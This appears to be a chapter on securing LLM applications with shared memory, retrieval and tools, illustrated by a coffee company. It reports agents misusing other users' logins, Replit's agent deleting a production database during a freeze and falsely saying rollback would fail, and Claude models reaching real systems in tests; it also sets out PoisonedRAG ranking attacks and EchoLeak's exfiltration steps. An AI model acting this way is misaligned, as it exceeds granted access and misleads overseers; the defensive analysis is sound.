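A shared note can also harm another user even when it contains nothing private and everyone is allowed to read it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. It happens when an agent saves something that was right for one user and later applies it to another, for whom it is wrong.

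In their example, three people ask an agent about a hospital database:

1. User A asks for the number of patients "last year". The agent takes this to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0.
2. User B asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and saves B's definition in the shared memory.
3. User C asks A's question in A's words. The agent applies B's definition and answers 2, which is wrong.

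C has no reason to doubt the number and can't see where it came from.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions of this kind, such as a special definition, a rounding rule or a way of counting. They gave two agents related tasks from other users, using only tasks that each agent solved correctly without the convention. One agent wrote code to query two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU, and reused its earlier solutions. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace where all users shared one conversation history.

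The conventions changed the later result in 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% in Slack. On eICU, 98% of these failures were wrong answers that looked normal. The conventions were chosen to clash with the later tasks, so the rates measure how easily an agent carries a convention over, not how often this happens in a real office. All the runs used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model clean each interaction before saving it. The model removed personal preferences and special definitions, kept the reusable parts, and saved nothing if it couldn't separate the two.

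| Shared memory | Contamination without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU solutions | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III solutions | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the memory contained only text. The database agent also saved program code, which the cleaning left mostly intact. Cleaning might delete the sentence asking for whole numbers but leave the rounding function in the code, and the agent would copy that function into its next answer. Conventions about the whole procedure were the hardest to remove because they affected the entire program. On MIMIC-III, cleaning reduced this type of contamination only from 44% to 41%. The researchers suggest that agents could write new code from a cleaned description of the task instead of reusing old code.

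At the coffee company, a café owner who makes 200 cups a day might tell the assistant that the machine needs descaling every week. If the assistant saves this as a general tip, it will give the same advice to somebody who makes two cups a day. Removing the café owner's name would protect their privacy but wouldn't correct the advice. The tip needs to include the conditions under which it applies.

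### When an agent uses another person's login

The consequences are more serious when a shared note contains a password. An agent working for Bob might find Alice's airline login in the shared memory and change Alice's flight instead of Bob's. The agent would be a confused deputy, which is a program that uses one person's authority while acting for another. The airline's website would normally accept the login because it is valid.

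So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied how often this happens in AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users and working versions of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They put all 763 distinct logins from the users' past sessions into one shared memory and checked what a search would return for 414 tasks. In their main configuration, the five notes added to the context included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. This happened for at least one app in 99.5% of tasks.

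Agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with the latter notes.

To find out when agents do use another user's credentials, So and colleagues created a stress test. They took an otherwise accurate memory and replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login. The notes appeared under a heading that described them as credentials from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. The only warning was that the username didn't match the user's name. All seven models used the other person's login in 80 to 94% of runs, and the other person's account changed in 11 to 43%.

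The test was deliberately difficult. When the researchers restored the user's own login alongside the other one, misuse by DeepSeek Flash fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1, and misuse by Sonnet 5 from 31 to 0. The danger is greatest when the memory returns only one login and presents it as the user's, but it belongs to somebody else. This could easily happen with a new user who has no saved logins yet.

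Checking only whether the agent completed its task would have missed some of the harm. In 29 runs with three of the models, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, DeepSeek Flash used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and passed all nine tests. The agents also rarely checked whose account they had entered. In an earlier set of tests, DeepSeek Flash looked at the profile after 12 of 98 such logins, and Sonnet 5 after 5 of 116.

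### From exposure to harm

So and colleagues separate three events. Exposure (E) means another user's login enters the context. Use (U) means the agent acts in that user's account. Change (C) means the account's data is different at the end, which they count as harm.

The usual rule for joint probabilities gives the chance that all three happen in a run:

P(E and U and C) = P(E) × P(U given E) × P(C given E and U)

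Two assumptions simplify this:

- **An agent can enter another person's account only with a login from its context.** Use then always involves exposure, so "E and U" means the same as U.
- **Only a session logged in to an account can change the data that the study checks.** A change then always involves use, so "E and U and C" means the same as C.

The result is:

**P(C) = P(E) × P(U given E) × P(C given U)**

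The probability of harm is the probability of exposure, times the probability of use given exposure, times the probability of an account change given use. This assumes that use requires exposure and that an account change requires use. Both assumptions held in AppWorld. None of the 500 runs without memory acted in another user's account, and none of the 675 audited runs without another user's login changed another user's account.

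In the stress test, exposure is 1 because every context contained another user's login. Sonnet 5 used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the account in 15 of those 31, so the rate of harm is 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. With ordinary search results, exposure was almost as high, but DeepSeek Flash used another login in at most 3 of 60 runs. The rate of harm in that test therefore couldn't exceed 5%. An evaluation that stopped at exposure would have rated the two situations about the same. (The formula needs the share of runs with an exposed login, so the 84.7% doesn't fit into it directly, because it counts apps.)

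The formula leaves out some kinds of harm. In Gmail, most of the misuse was reading the other person's mail, which changes nothing in the account. Showing someone a stranger's password is also harmful, even if nobody uses it. In systems where people can share files or edit each other's documents, an agent could damage another user's data from its own user's account. The second assumption then fails, and the formula covers only harm done through someone else's login.

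### How naming the owner changes behaviour

The wording of a saved login made a large difference. A record lists the app, username and password, with or without the owner's name in brackets at the end. A narrative note describes an earlier session in a sentence, which can begin by saying whom the session was for. These are the numbers of runs, out of 35, in which each model used the other person's login:

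| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner at end | Narrative, no owner | Narrative, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the owner is named. Including an earlier set of 60 paired runs on two of the models, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Nearly all of the improvement came from four models, because the other three rarely acted on the narrative notes even when the owner was not named.

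When the usernames were phone numbers, naming the notes' owners still cut misuse from 17 of 35 runs to none for both DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5, so the models weren't simply comparing the owner's name with the username. But the context also has to identify the current user. Agents misused notes with a named owner in 9 of 95 runs when no line gave the current user's name, and in 1 of 390 when one did.

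A general instruction helped less. The researchers told the agents to use a saved login only if it belonged to the person making the request. With ownerless records, this reduced misuse from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek Flash, but only from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet 5.

When the memory contained only the user's own logins, agents relied less on the narrative notes than on plain records and completed three to five fewer tasks per model. Records that began with the owner's name did not reduce reliance, and they cut misuse to 4 of 35 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Sonnet 5.

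### What shared memory adds and what it exposes

Shared memory can make agents considerably more useful. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured both this benefit and the effect of shared memory on privacy in 265 invented workplace scenarios. Each scenario specifies which facts the task requires and which people may know each fact. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment. Every task can be completed within these limits.

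In the memory experiment, each employee had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents exchanged messages. The researchers compared agents that had no memory store with agents that each had a private store and also shared one that all of them could read and write. With memory, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, depending on how strongly their instructions stressed privacy. But the share of restricted facts that became available to the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%.

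In these figures, a fact counts as exposed if it appeared in any of three runs somewhere the wrong person's agent could read it, even if that agent never used it. This is exposure in So and colleagues' terms, so the rate of actual harm could be much lower.

The measured effect on privacy also depended on where the researchers looked. Under the strictest privacy instruction, the share of inappropriate facts in the agents' messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% once they had memory, so an audit of the messages alone would have recorded an improvement. But the agents were also sending fewer messages, because they could read the facts from memory instead of asking for them.

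Giving each user a separate agent without shared memory can reduce leaks but lead to worse decisions. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models, first as a single agent with access to all the information and then as separate agents that had to ask each other for it. On GPT-6 Astra, separate agents revealed 12% of the facts that were inappropriate to share, compared with 19% for the single agent, but they made the right decision in only 42% of tasks, compared with 76%. With every model and arrangement, at least 80% of runs either leaked something or missed a fact the task required.

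Models were good at leaving out private facts unrelated to the task. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed 0.2% of them. It revealed 36% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 43% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A filter that looks only for obviously sensitive topics would probably miss many of these.

### Comparing the controls

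**Separate memory stores** for each user give the strongest protection. When So and colleagues tested 54 combinations of note style and search method, another user's login appeared for between 29% and nearly 100% of the required apps. Only dividing the memory by user removed the exposure, but an application that does this also loses the lessons that users could safely share.

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tried to keep both. Their system, MIXUA, assigns each note to one of four audiences: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everybody. It separates private material from reusable lessons before writing notes, and a note made from private material can only go into its owner's memory. The researchers compared it with simpler designs, using five invented users and seven agents:

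| Memory design | Gain in task success over no memory | Preferences remembered |
|---|---|---|
| One store for each user–agent pair | 4.3 points | 80% |
| One store for each user | 8.8 points | 37% |
| One store for everybody | 11.5 points | 11% |
| MIXUA with regular review of its notes | 16.3 points | 89% |

The researchers also planted private facts in files where the agents might find them. Across MIXUA's variants, they found one of these facts in memory that other users could read in at most 0.02% of checks. Users' preferences leaked more often, in 0.9 to 4.8% of checks. Wang and colleagues warn that these low rates don't justify using shared memory without access control. They didn't test users who deliberately wrote misleading lessons.

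**Ownership filters** remove other people's notes before the model sees them. They work only if the software knows who owns each note, which is hard to reconstruct later. In a test by So and colleagues, a model given a list of users identified the owners of 69% of unlabelled logins, but of none with a phone number as the username. Filtering by these guesses reduced misuse by DeepSeek Flash from 35 of 60 runs to none. However, it left 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks with no notes, because most of the notes found belonged to other people.

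The software should therefore record each note's owner when it saves the note, and identify the owner from the user's login session, not from the conversation. Every summary, extracted fact or code that draws on the note needs the same owner restriction. The software also has to filter notes by owner before it ranks them or removes duplicates, or it can reproduce the faults that Deng found.

**Checks on returned data** compare the owner with the current user just before the data leaves the store. OpenAI added one after its cache fault, and Margalit and colleagues show why every way of reaching a note needs one. Such a check can catch earlier mistakes, but only if the ownership record is correct. It would have let Bob see Alice's meeting, because a blank owner meant everybody could read the note. A safer design refuses any note without an owner and requires a separate, deliberate mark for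 notes that everybody may see.

**Owner labels** in the text affect how the model uses a note it has already received. They are easy to add, but they can't enforce anything, and a wrong label can do harm. When the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner of another person's login, DeepSeek Flash used it in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 in 19. With the owner's name at the start of a record, those numbers rose to 32 and 30, about as high as with no label.

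**Checking what the model produces** is another option. In *PiSAs*, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent surfaced 25% of the inappropriate facts without a checker and 6% with one such checker. The agent also gathered fewer of the necessary facts with the checker, down from 97% to 78%.

The coffee company can keep each customer's details in a separate store tied to their account, and use a small shared store for advice about the machines. Before a tip enters the shared store, an employee could check that it names no customer and states when it applies. For example, a tip to descale weekly could say that it applies to machines that make 200 cups a day. Passwords don't need to be in either store. Separate stores won't correct a bad note. The scammer's refund address could still mislead the customer who pasted it into the chat, but the assistant wouldn't pass it on to anyone else.

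## Document retrieval: what the application reads and who may see it

The coffee company's return rule fits in the system prompt, but its repair manuals run to thousands of pages. So the company adds retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Retrieval lets the model answer from documents that were not in its training data. But anyone who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers, and a customer may be able to read a private document by asking about its subject.

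### How the software finds a passage

The procedure has five steps, and the first three happen before any customer asks a question:

1. The software splits each document into passages, often about a paragraph long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software saves the passages and their vectors in an index.
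4. When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the software compares this with the vectors in the index.
5. The software puts the closest few passages, often five, in the context with the question.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, it is:

**cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)**

The dot product q · p multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in p and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

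Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "Can I return an opened machine?" becomes (3, 4), which has a length of 5:

| Passage | Vector p | q · p | Length of p | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning opened machines | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Warranty repairs | (12, 5) | 56 | 13 | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| Descaling | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

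If the software takes the top two, the passages on returns and warranty repairs enter the context. The score doesn't reflect whether a passage is true or up to date, who wrote it, or whether this customer may read it. An old returns policy with a 60-day limit would score about as high as the current one. Some systems rank by shared keywords instead, or combine the two methods, but those rankings leave out the same factors.

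### How much retrieval improves answers

A document that contains the answer can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models 1,000 ordinary factual questions. The models answered 4 to 10% correctly without documents and 82 to 92% correctly with such a document. When the context mixed useful evidence with distracting passages, accuracy fell to 20 to 33%.

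These were fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model has already learned more facts and would probably gain less from retrieval on general knowledge, but even the largest can't have learned a returns policy that the company changed last week. The test counted only correct answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a made-up reply. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite Shuster and colleagues (2021) for the finding that retrieval reduces invented statements in conversation.

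The gain therefore depends heavily on which passages reach the context. The coffee company can improve its assistant by deleting outdated policies without changing the model.

### How private documents reach the wrong reader

On a company's shared drive, the file system checks whether each employee may open each file. Indexing copies the files' text out of that system. Unless developers also copy the permissions and keep them current, the index lacks the current rules on who may read the text.

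Suppose the coffee company indexes its whole drive, including a sheet with the lowest prices its sales staff may accept. A customer asks about a discount on ten machines. The search works as designed and returns the price sheet as the closest match, so the assistant quotes the lowest price even though the customer didn't attack anything.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of search as taking no account of who is asking. Early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. The vectors need protection too, because Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software can turn a vector back into most of its original text. Anyone who can read the vectors can therefore read much of the collection. Deleting a document may not remove its vectors immediately. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies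 of RAG defences, describes an experiment in which vectors marked as deleted stayed recoverable in the index until someone rebuilt it.

Developers can check permissions at several points. They can keep a document out of the index, have the database search only the passages the user may read, filter the matches after the search, or inspect the finished answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that late checks are much riskier than early ones. In one study they cite, a system that checked permissions only after searching exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, applying the permission rule to every database row before returning anything reduced leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

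The second result is a drop from about two leaks to none, which could be chance, and the two systems are too different to compare directly. A better argument for the early check is that forbidden text can't end up in the context, a log or a cache if it never leaves the database.

An early check works only if the permission records are correct. Some systems instead use a language model to infer a user's role or a document's sensitivity, which is less reliable. One such filter scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another confidentiality filter caught only 74% of the cases it should have when users didn't name the project.

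Checking the answer is an even weaker defense, because a model can reveal a fact in new words. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed wording copied from protected documents. It eliminated all copied passages of 20 tokens, but an automated attacker that could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

An application can expose sensitive information even when every document has the correct permissions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless passages from several documents to infer something sensitive, much as the agents in the memory tests did with notes about appointments.

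### Planted documents that win the ranking

An attacker who can add a document can try to change the application's answers. The attack works only if the document ranks high enough to enter the context and the model then uses its claims or follows its instructions.

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), made this attack well known. In the simplest version, the attacker writes a false passage and puts the expected question in front of it, which brings the passage's vector closer to the question's. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), reports that one such document was enough to make Llama 2 give the attacker's answer to 58% of a set of general-knowledge questions.

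Many earlier tests of indirect prompt injection placed the hostile text directly in the context. Chang and colleagues instead tested whether it would rank high enough to be retrieved. They planted one document per question in 11 public collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and checked whether it reached the top five. Documents containing only hostile instructions never did. Repeating the question in the document helped on some collections, but on one of the hardest, the document reached the top five only about 20% of the time.

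They then had a program search for a short string of words that would move the document's vector closer to the question's. With a string of 5 to 10 tokens, the planted document almost always reached the top five in seven of the collections. On the harder collections, about 15 tokens usually gave a success rate above 80%. Preparing a document for one question cost as little as $0.21 in embedding-model fees.

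The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, because a planted passage has to score higher than the lowest-ranked passage that would otherwise be retrieved. Questions that a company has barely documented are therefore the easiest to attack. On the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average cosine of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. In the coffee company's example, a planted passage needs a cosine above 0.86 to enter the top two. If the company had no passage on warranty repairs, the descaling advice would rank second, and any cosine above 0 would be enough.

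The attacker also needs to anticipate the question and, usually, the embedding model. Strings that the program prepared with one small model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on an OpenAI model, though strings prepared with the OpenAI model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

Once a planted document was in the context, models often followed it. One document told the model to answer "Yes" to everything, and most of the 11 open models did so on nearly all the collections. The researchers also planted an email in the mailbox of an agent that could run code. The email got GPT-4o to send out the user's private login keys in 2 to 4% of runs when it worked alone, and in up to 80% when it ran several cooperating agents. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code carried out the request because it came from another agent, and that the email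 itself was never in its context. These rates may not apply to current models. A better language model wouldn't fix the ranking problem, because it doesn't change which passages the search returns.

Simple defences did little to stop the planted documents. Rewording the user's question before the search usually reduced their success by less than 10%, and attackers who prepared for several wordings made up the loss. Filtering out unnatural text and randomly hiding some of the words both failed once the attackers adapted. The researchers didn't test combined keyword and vector search, or reranking, in which a second model scores the best matches again, though either might help.

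If the coffee company indexes a customer forum with its manuals, a stranger can write a post about refunds for recalled machines and include a fake support number. Like the scammer's refund address in the memory store, the fake number works without any hidden command.

### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak data

A retrieved document can also contain instructions for the model. The best-known case in a workplace product is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that can search a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports:

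1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's injection detector doesn't flag them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The search finds the email and places it in the context along with internal information.
3. The model follows the instructions. It writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes the sensitive information. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary external links but misses a less common way of writing them.
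4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. It blocks unknown websites, but the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service requests the image from the attacker's server and so delivers the information.

The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. One of the instructions was not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer didn't show its source.

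Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by attackers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Every permission check could have worked correctly during this attack, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the internal files, and Copilot searched with the employee's permissions. The attack was possible because the application put a stranger's text next to private data and could also contact outside servers.

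*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to EchoLeak that a researcher reported in February 2024. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. This attack was less automatic than EchoLeak because the user had to click the link for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but the fix evidently didn't prevent every similar attack.

A later case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent browsed from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer, and blocking images in the user's app would not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported, and there was no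 evidence of a campaign against real users.

### Whether retrieval weakens refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversations without retrieved documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models still refuse when the context includes documents. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. A separate model judged the answers. Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval.

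The researchers also sorted the retrieved paragraphs by whether they contained harmful answers. These are the rates of unsafe answers for five of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

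Only 5.3% of the searches returned an unsafe document, so unsafe documents explain little of the increase. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as rewriting a passage on police GPS trackers as advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. Gemma's low rates are misleading because it was bad at using documents and often failed to answer harmless questions too.

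The retrieval runs in this comparison changed two things at once, adding documents and telling the model to answer from them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes by controlling which documents the models received. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when one document contained the answer, and least often when the documents were on an unrelated topic, such as gardening. A longer context alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their normal rate or below, Phi-4 at a slightly higher rate than normal, and Qwen-2.5-7B at a clearly higher rate.

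Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a broader effect than *RAG-Safety-Bench* did. They gave eight open models a tool for fetching web pages, and the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a relevant page to 47.1% with one. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, while unrelated pages did not raise it. Four of the eight models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which may partly explain the difference from *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Among stronger commercial models, pages opposing the act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but raised those of two Gemini models by about 0.4 and 0.6.

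*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), by the same researchers, examines the model's earlier decision about whether to fetch the page at all. Seven open models each received 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. Individual models fetched the page for between 8 and 90% of the requests. After a fetch, they gave a harmful answer in 74.5% of cases on average.

The experiment had no matching run without the tool, so that figure doesn't show that fetching caused the harm. A model that fetches a page for a harmful request may also be more likely to answer it even without the tool. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool but still gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the requests where it didn't.

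The study's clearer finding is that a model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still act on it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also refused in writing in the same turn. Training on written refusals alone reduced harmful fetching by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models that could still use the tool normally. The other four runs were inconclusive, mostly because the models stopped using the tool properly.

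None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. A developer can check a current model by rerunning the usual refusal tests with relevant documents in the context. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, filtering the answers reduced harmful ones to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without, but the filter wrongly flagged 21 to 25% of acceptable answers.

### Controls, from the index to the answer

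The coffee company can prevent the price-sheet leak by giving its public assistant a separate index that contains only documents the company would publish on its website. The software then doesn't need to decide which customer may read what. Employees can have their own assistant with a second index. The company then has to maintain both indexes and still restrict access within the staff index, because most employees shouldn't see salaries.

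As with pooled memories, the database should search only the parts of the staff index that the logged-in user may read. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for company-wide AI controls, recommends recording each search, who made it, which document versions it found, and why the system allowed or refused access. If someone discovers a wrong permission, these records help the company find out who saw the document. The records also need protection because they contain sensitive questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that access and privacy controls commonly make retrieval slower or less useful.

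Permissions can change after indexing. If an employee moves from finance to sales, the index may still list the old role. Before adding the best matches to the context, the software can check the user's permissions for them in the original file system, which adds little work because there are only a few matches.

Vetting the documents reduces errors and attacks. The company should record who can add to each source, remove old policies, and keep the customer forum out of the index used to answer questions about refunds. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval, suggests removing sensitive details before indexing. Automatic filters for planted text can catch careless attempts, but Liu and colleagues report that attackers who knew how one detector worked got about 96% of their documents past it. Writing good pages on refunds and recalls also helps, because planted posts then have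 to compete with better material.

The software can label each passage with its source and date and tell the model not to follow instructions from outside the company, but the model may still follow them. Labels are more dependable when the software shows them to the reader, since someone who sees "customer forum, posted yesterday" has a reason to doubt a phone number from that forum. The software has to add these labels itself rather than rely on the model to list its sources, because an email can get the model to leave out its source, as EchoLeak's did.

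Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter separation, in which Copilot answers from internal sources by default and reads outside emails only when the user asks. This would have stopped EchoLeak as long as the employee was asking about internal work, but it would also make the assistant less useful to a salesperson who works mostly from customer emails. The attack could still work if the employee asked about the attacker's email and the software put internal files in the same context.

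Restricting links and images closes the route EchoLeak used to send data out. Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying links after a researcher showed that they could leak data. A less drastic option is to display only a few permitted kinds of formatting, so that links written in an unusual way are blocked by default. Approved websites also need checking, because one that forwards requests elsewhere, as the Teams service did, lets data reach sites that were never approved. Any tool that fetches web pages while running on the provider's servers needs the same restrictions, because otherwise an attack like ShadowLeak can send data out through it.

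The coffee company's assistant only needs to link to the company's own pages, so the model can choose a document number and the software can look up the web address in a fixed list. The model then can't write a customer's details into the address. This doesn't protect customers from a fake phone number in the text of an answer, so the company should still keep the forum out of the index.

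## Tool calls: when a wrong output becomes an action

Until now, the coffee company's assistant could do harm only through text it displayed or saved. The company then gives it two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A mistaken refund costs the company money even if nobody reads the conversation.

### One refund, step by step

A customer has sent back a grinder from order 4471 and asks for the money. The software has already put a description of each tool in the context. In simplified form, the one for refunds looks like this:

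```
name: issue_refund
purpose: Refund an item that the customer has returned.
arguments:
  order_id   (text)
  item       (text)
  amount_eur (number)
```

The model responds with a tool call:

```
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "4471",
    "item": "grinder",
    "amount_eur": 89.00
  }
}
```

This is still only text, and no money has moved. The software recognises the format and takes over. The whole sequence divides between the model and ordinary code as follows:

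| Step | What happens | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The software adds the tool's name, purpose and arguments to the context | Code |
| Request | The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments | Model |
| Validation | The software checks the call and accepts or rejects it | Code |
| Execution | The software sends the refund to the payment service with a credential | Code |
| Result | The software adds the payment service's reply to the context | Code |
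| Next output | The model answers the customer or makes another call | Model |

Here the company wrote the description itself. With tools that outsiders supply, a stranger writes it.

If validation only checks the format of a tool call, it confirms that the tool exists and that the amount is a number, so it would accept a refund of €8,900. Checking the call against the company's records is more useful because it can confirm that order 4471 belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund is no larger than what the customer paid.

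The credential used for a tool call determines what a mistaken call can affect. The payment service can check that a refund request is valid, but not whether the model understood the customer. If the credential belongs to a service account that can refund any order, a wrong order number can trigger a refund on any customer's purchase.

The model's final answer can also be wrong. The payment service may reject the refund while the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. The software should show the refund's status directly from the payment record.

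### Wrong calls without an attacker

An honest conversation can produce a bad call in several ways. The model may pick the wrong tool, for example by issuing a refund when the customer only asked whether one was possible. It may pick the right tool but enter the amount as 8900 because it assumed the tool took amounts in cents. It may also get everything right except the target. If the customer bought the same grinder twice and returned one, a refund on the other order passes both checks against the records.

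The model can also use access that its task doesn't require. An agent whose refund tool rejects a request might find an administrator's password in a log file and try it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list excessive privileges as a typical weakness of tool execution, along with weak schemas, which are argument definitions that accept inputs they should reject.

*Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that destructive actions in the company's tests fell from 25% to 0.8% over two model generations. It also repeats the card's warning that a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

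### Replit's deleted database

The best-known destructive case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it ran a command that erased the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

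Nobody had attacked the agent. The freeze existed only as text in the context, while the agent's database access let it delete everything. No code between the model's output and the database blocked the command.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent that makes the same mistake while working on new code should then destroy only a test copy. This is a better remedy than a more strongly worded freeze because it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. The false statement about the rollback was a separate error, and Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed it.

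### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Several cases from 2026 involved the wrong target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude had been assigned to break into systems, but these systems were real and their owners hadn't agreed to take part.

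Anthropic found the first three incidents after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four. These figures don't give a usable incident rate, since Claude presumably had internet access in only a small share of those transcripts.

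The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a related problem when testing Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

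The Claude models in these tests were given hacking tasks and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, so the cases are a poor guide to how often a customer-service agent would do something similar. But as in the Replit case, the system didn't enforce the limits that the models were told about. These models were told they had no internet access when they were still connected.

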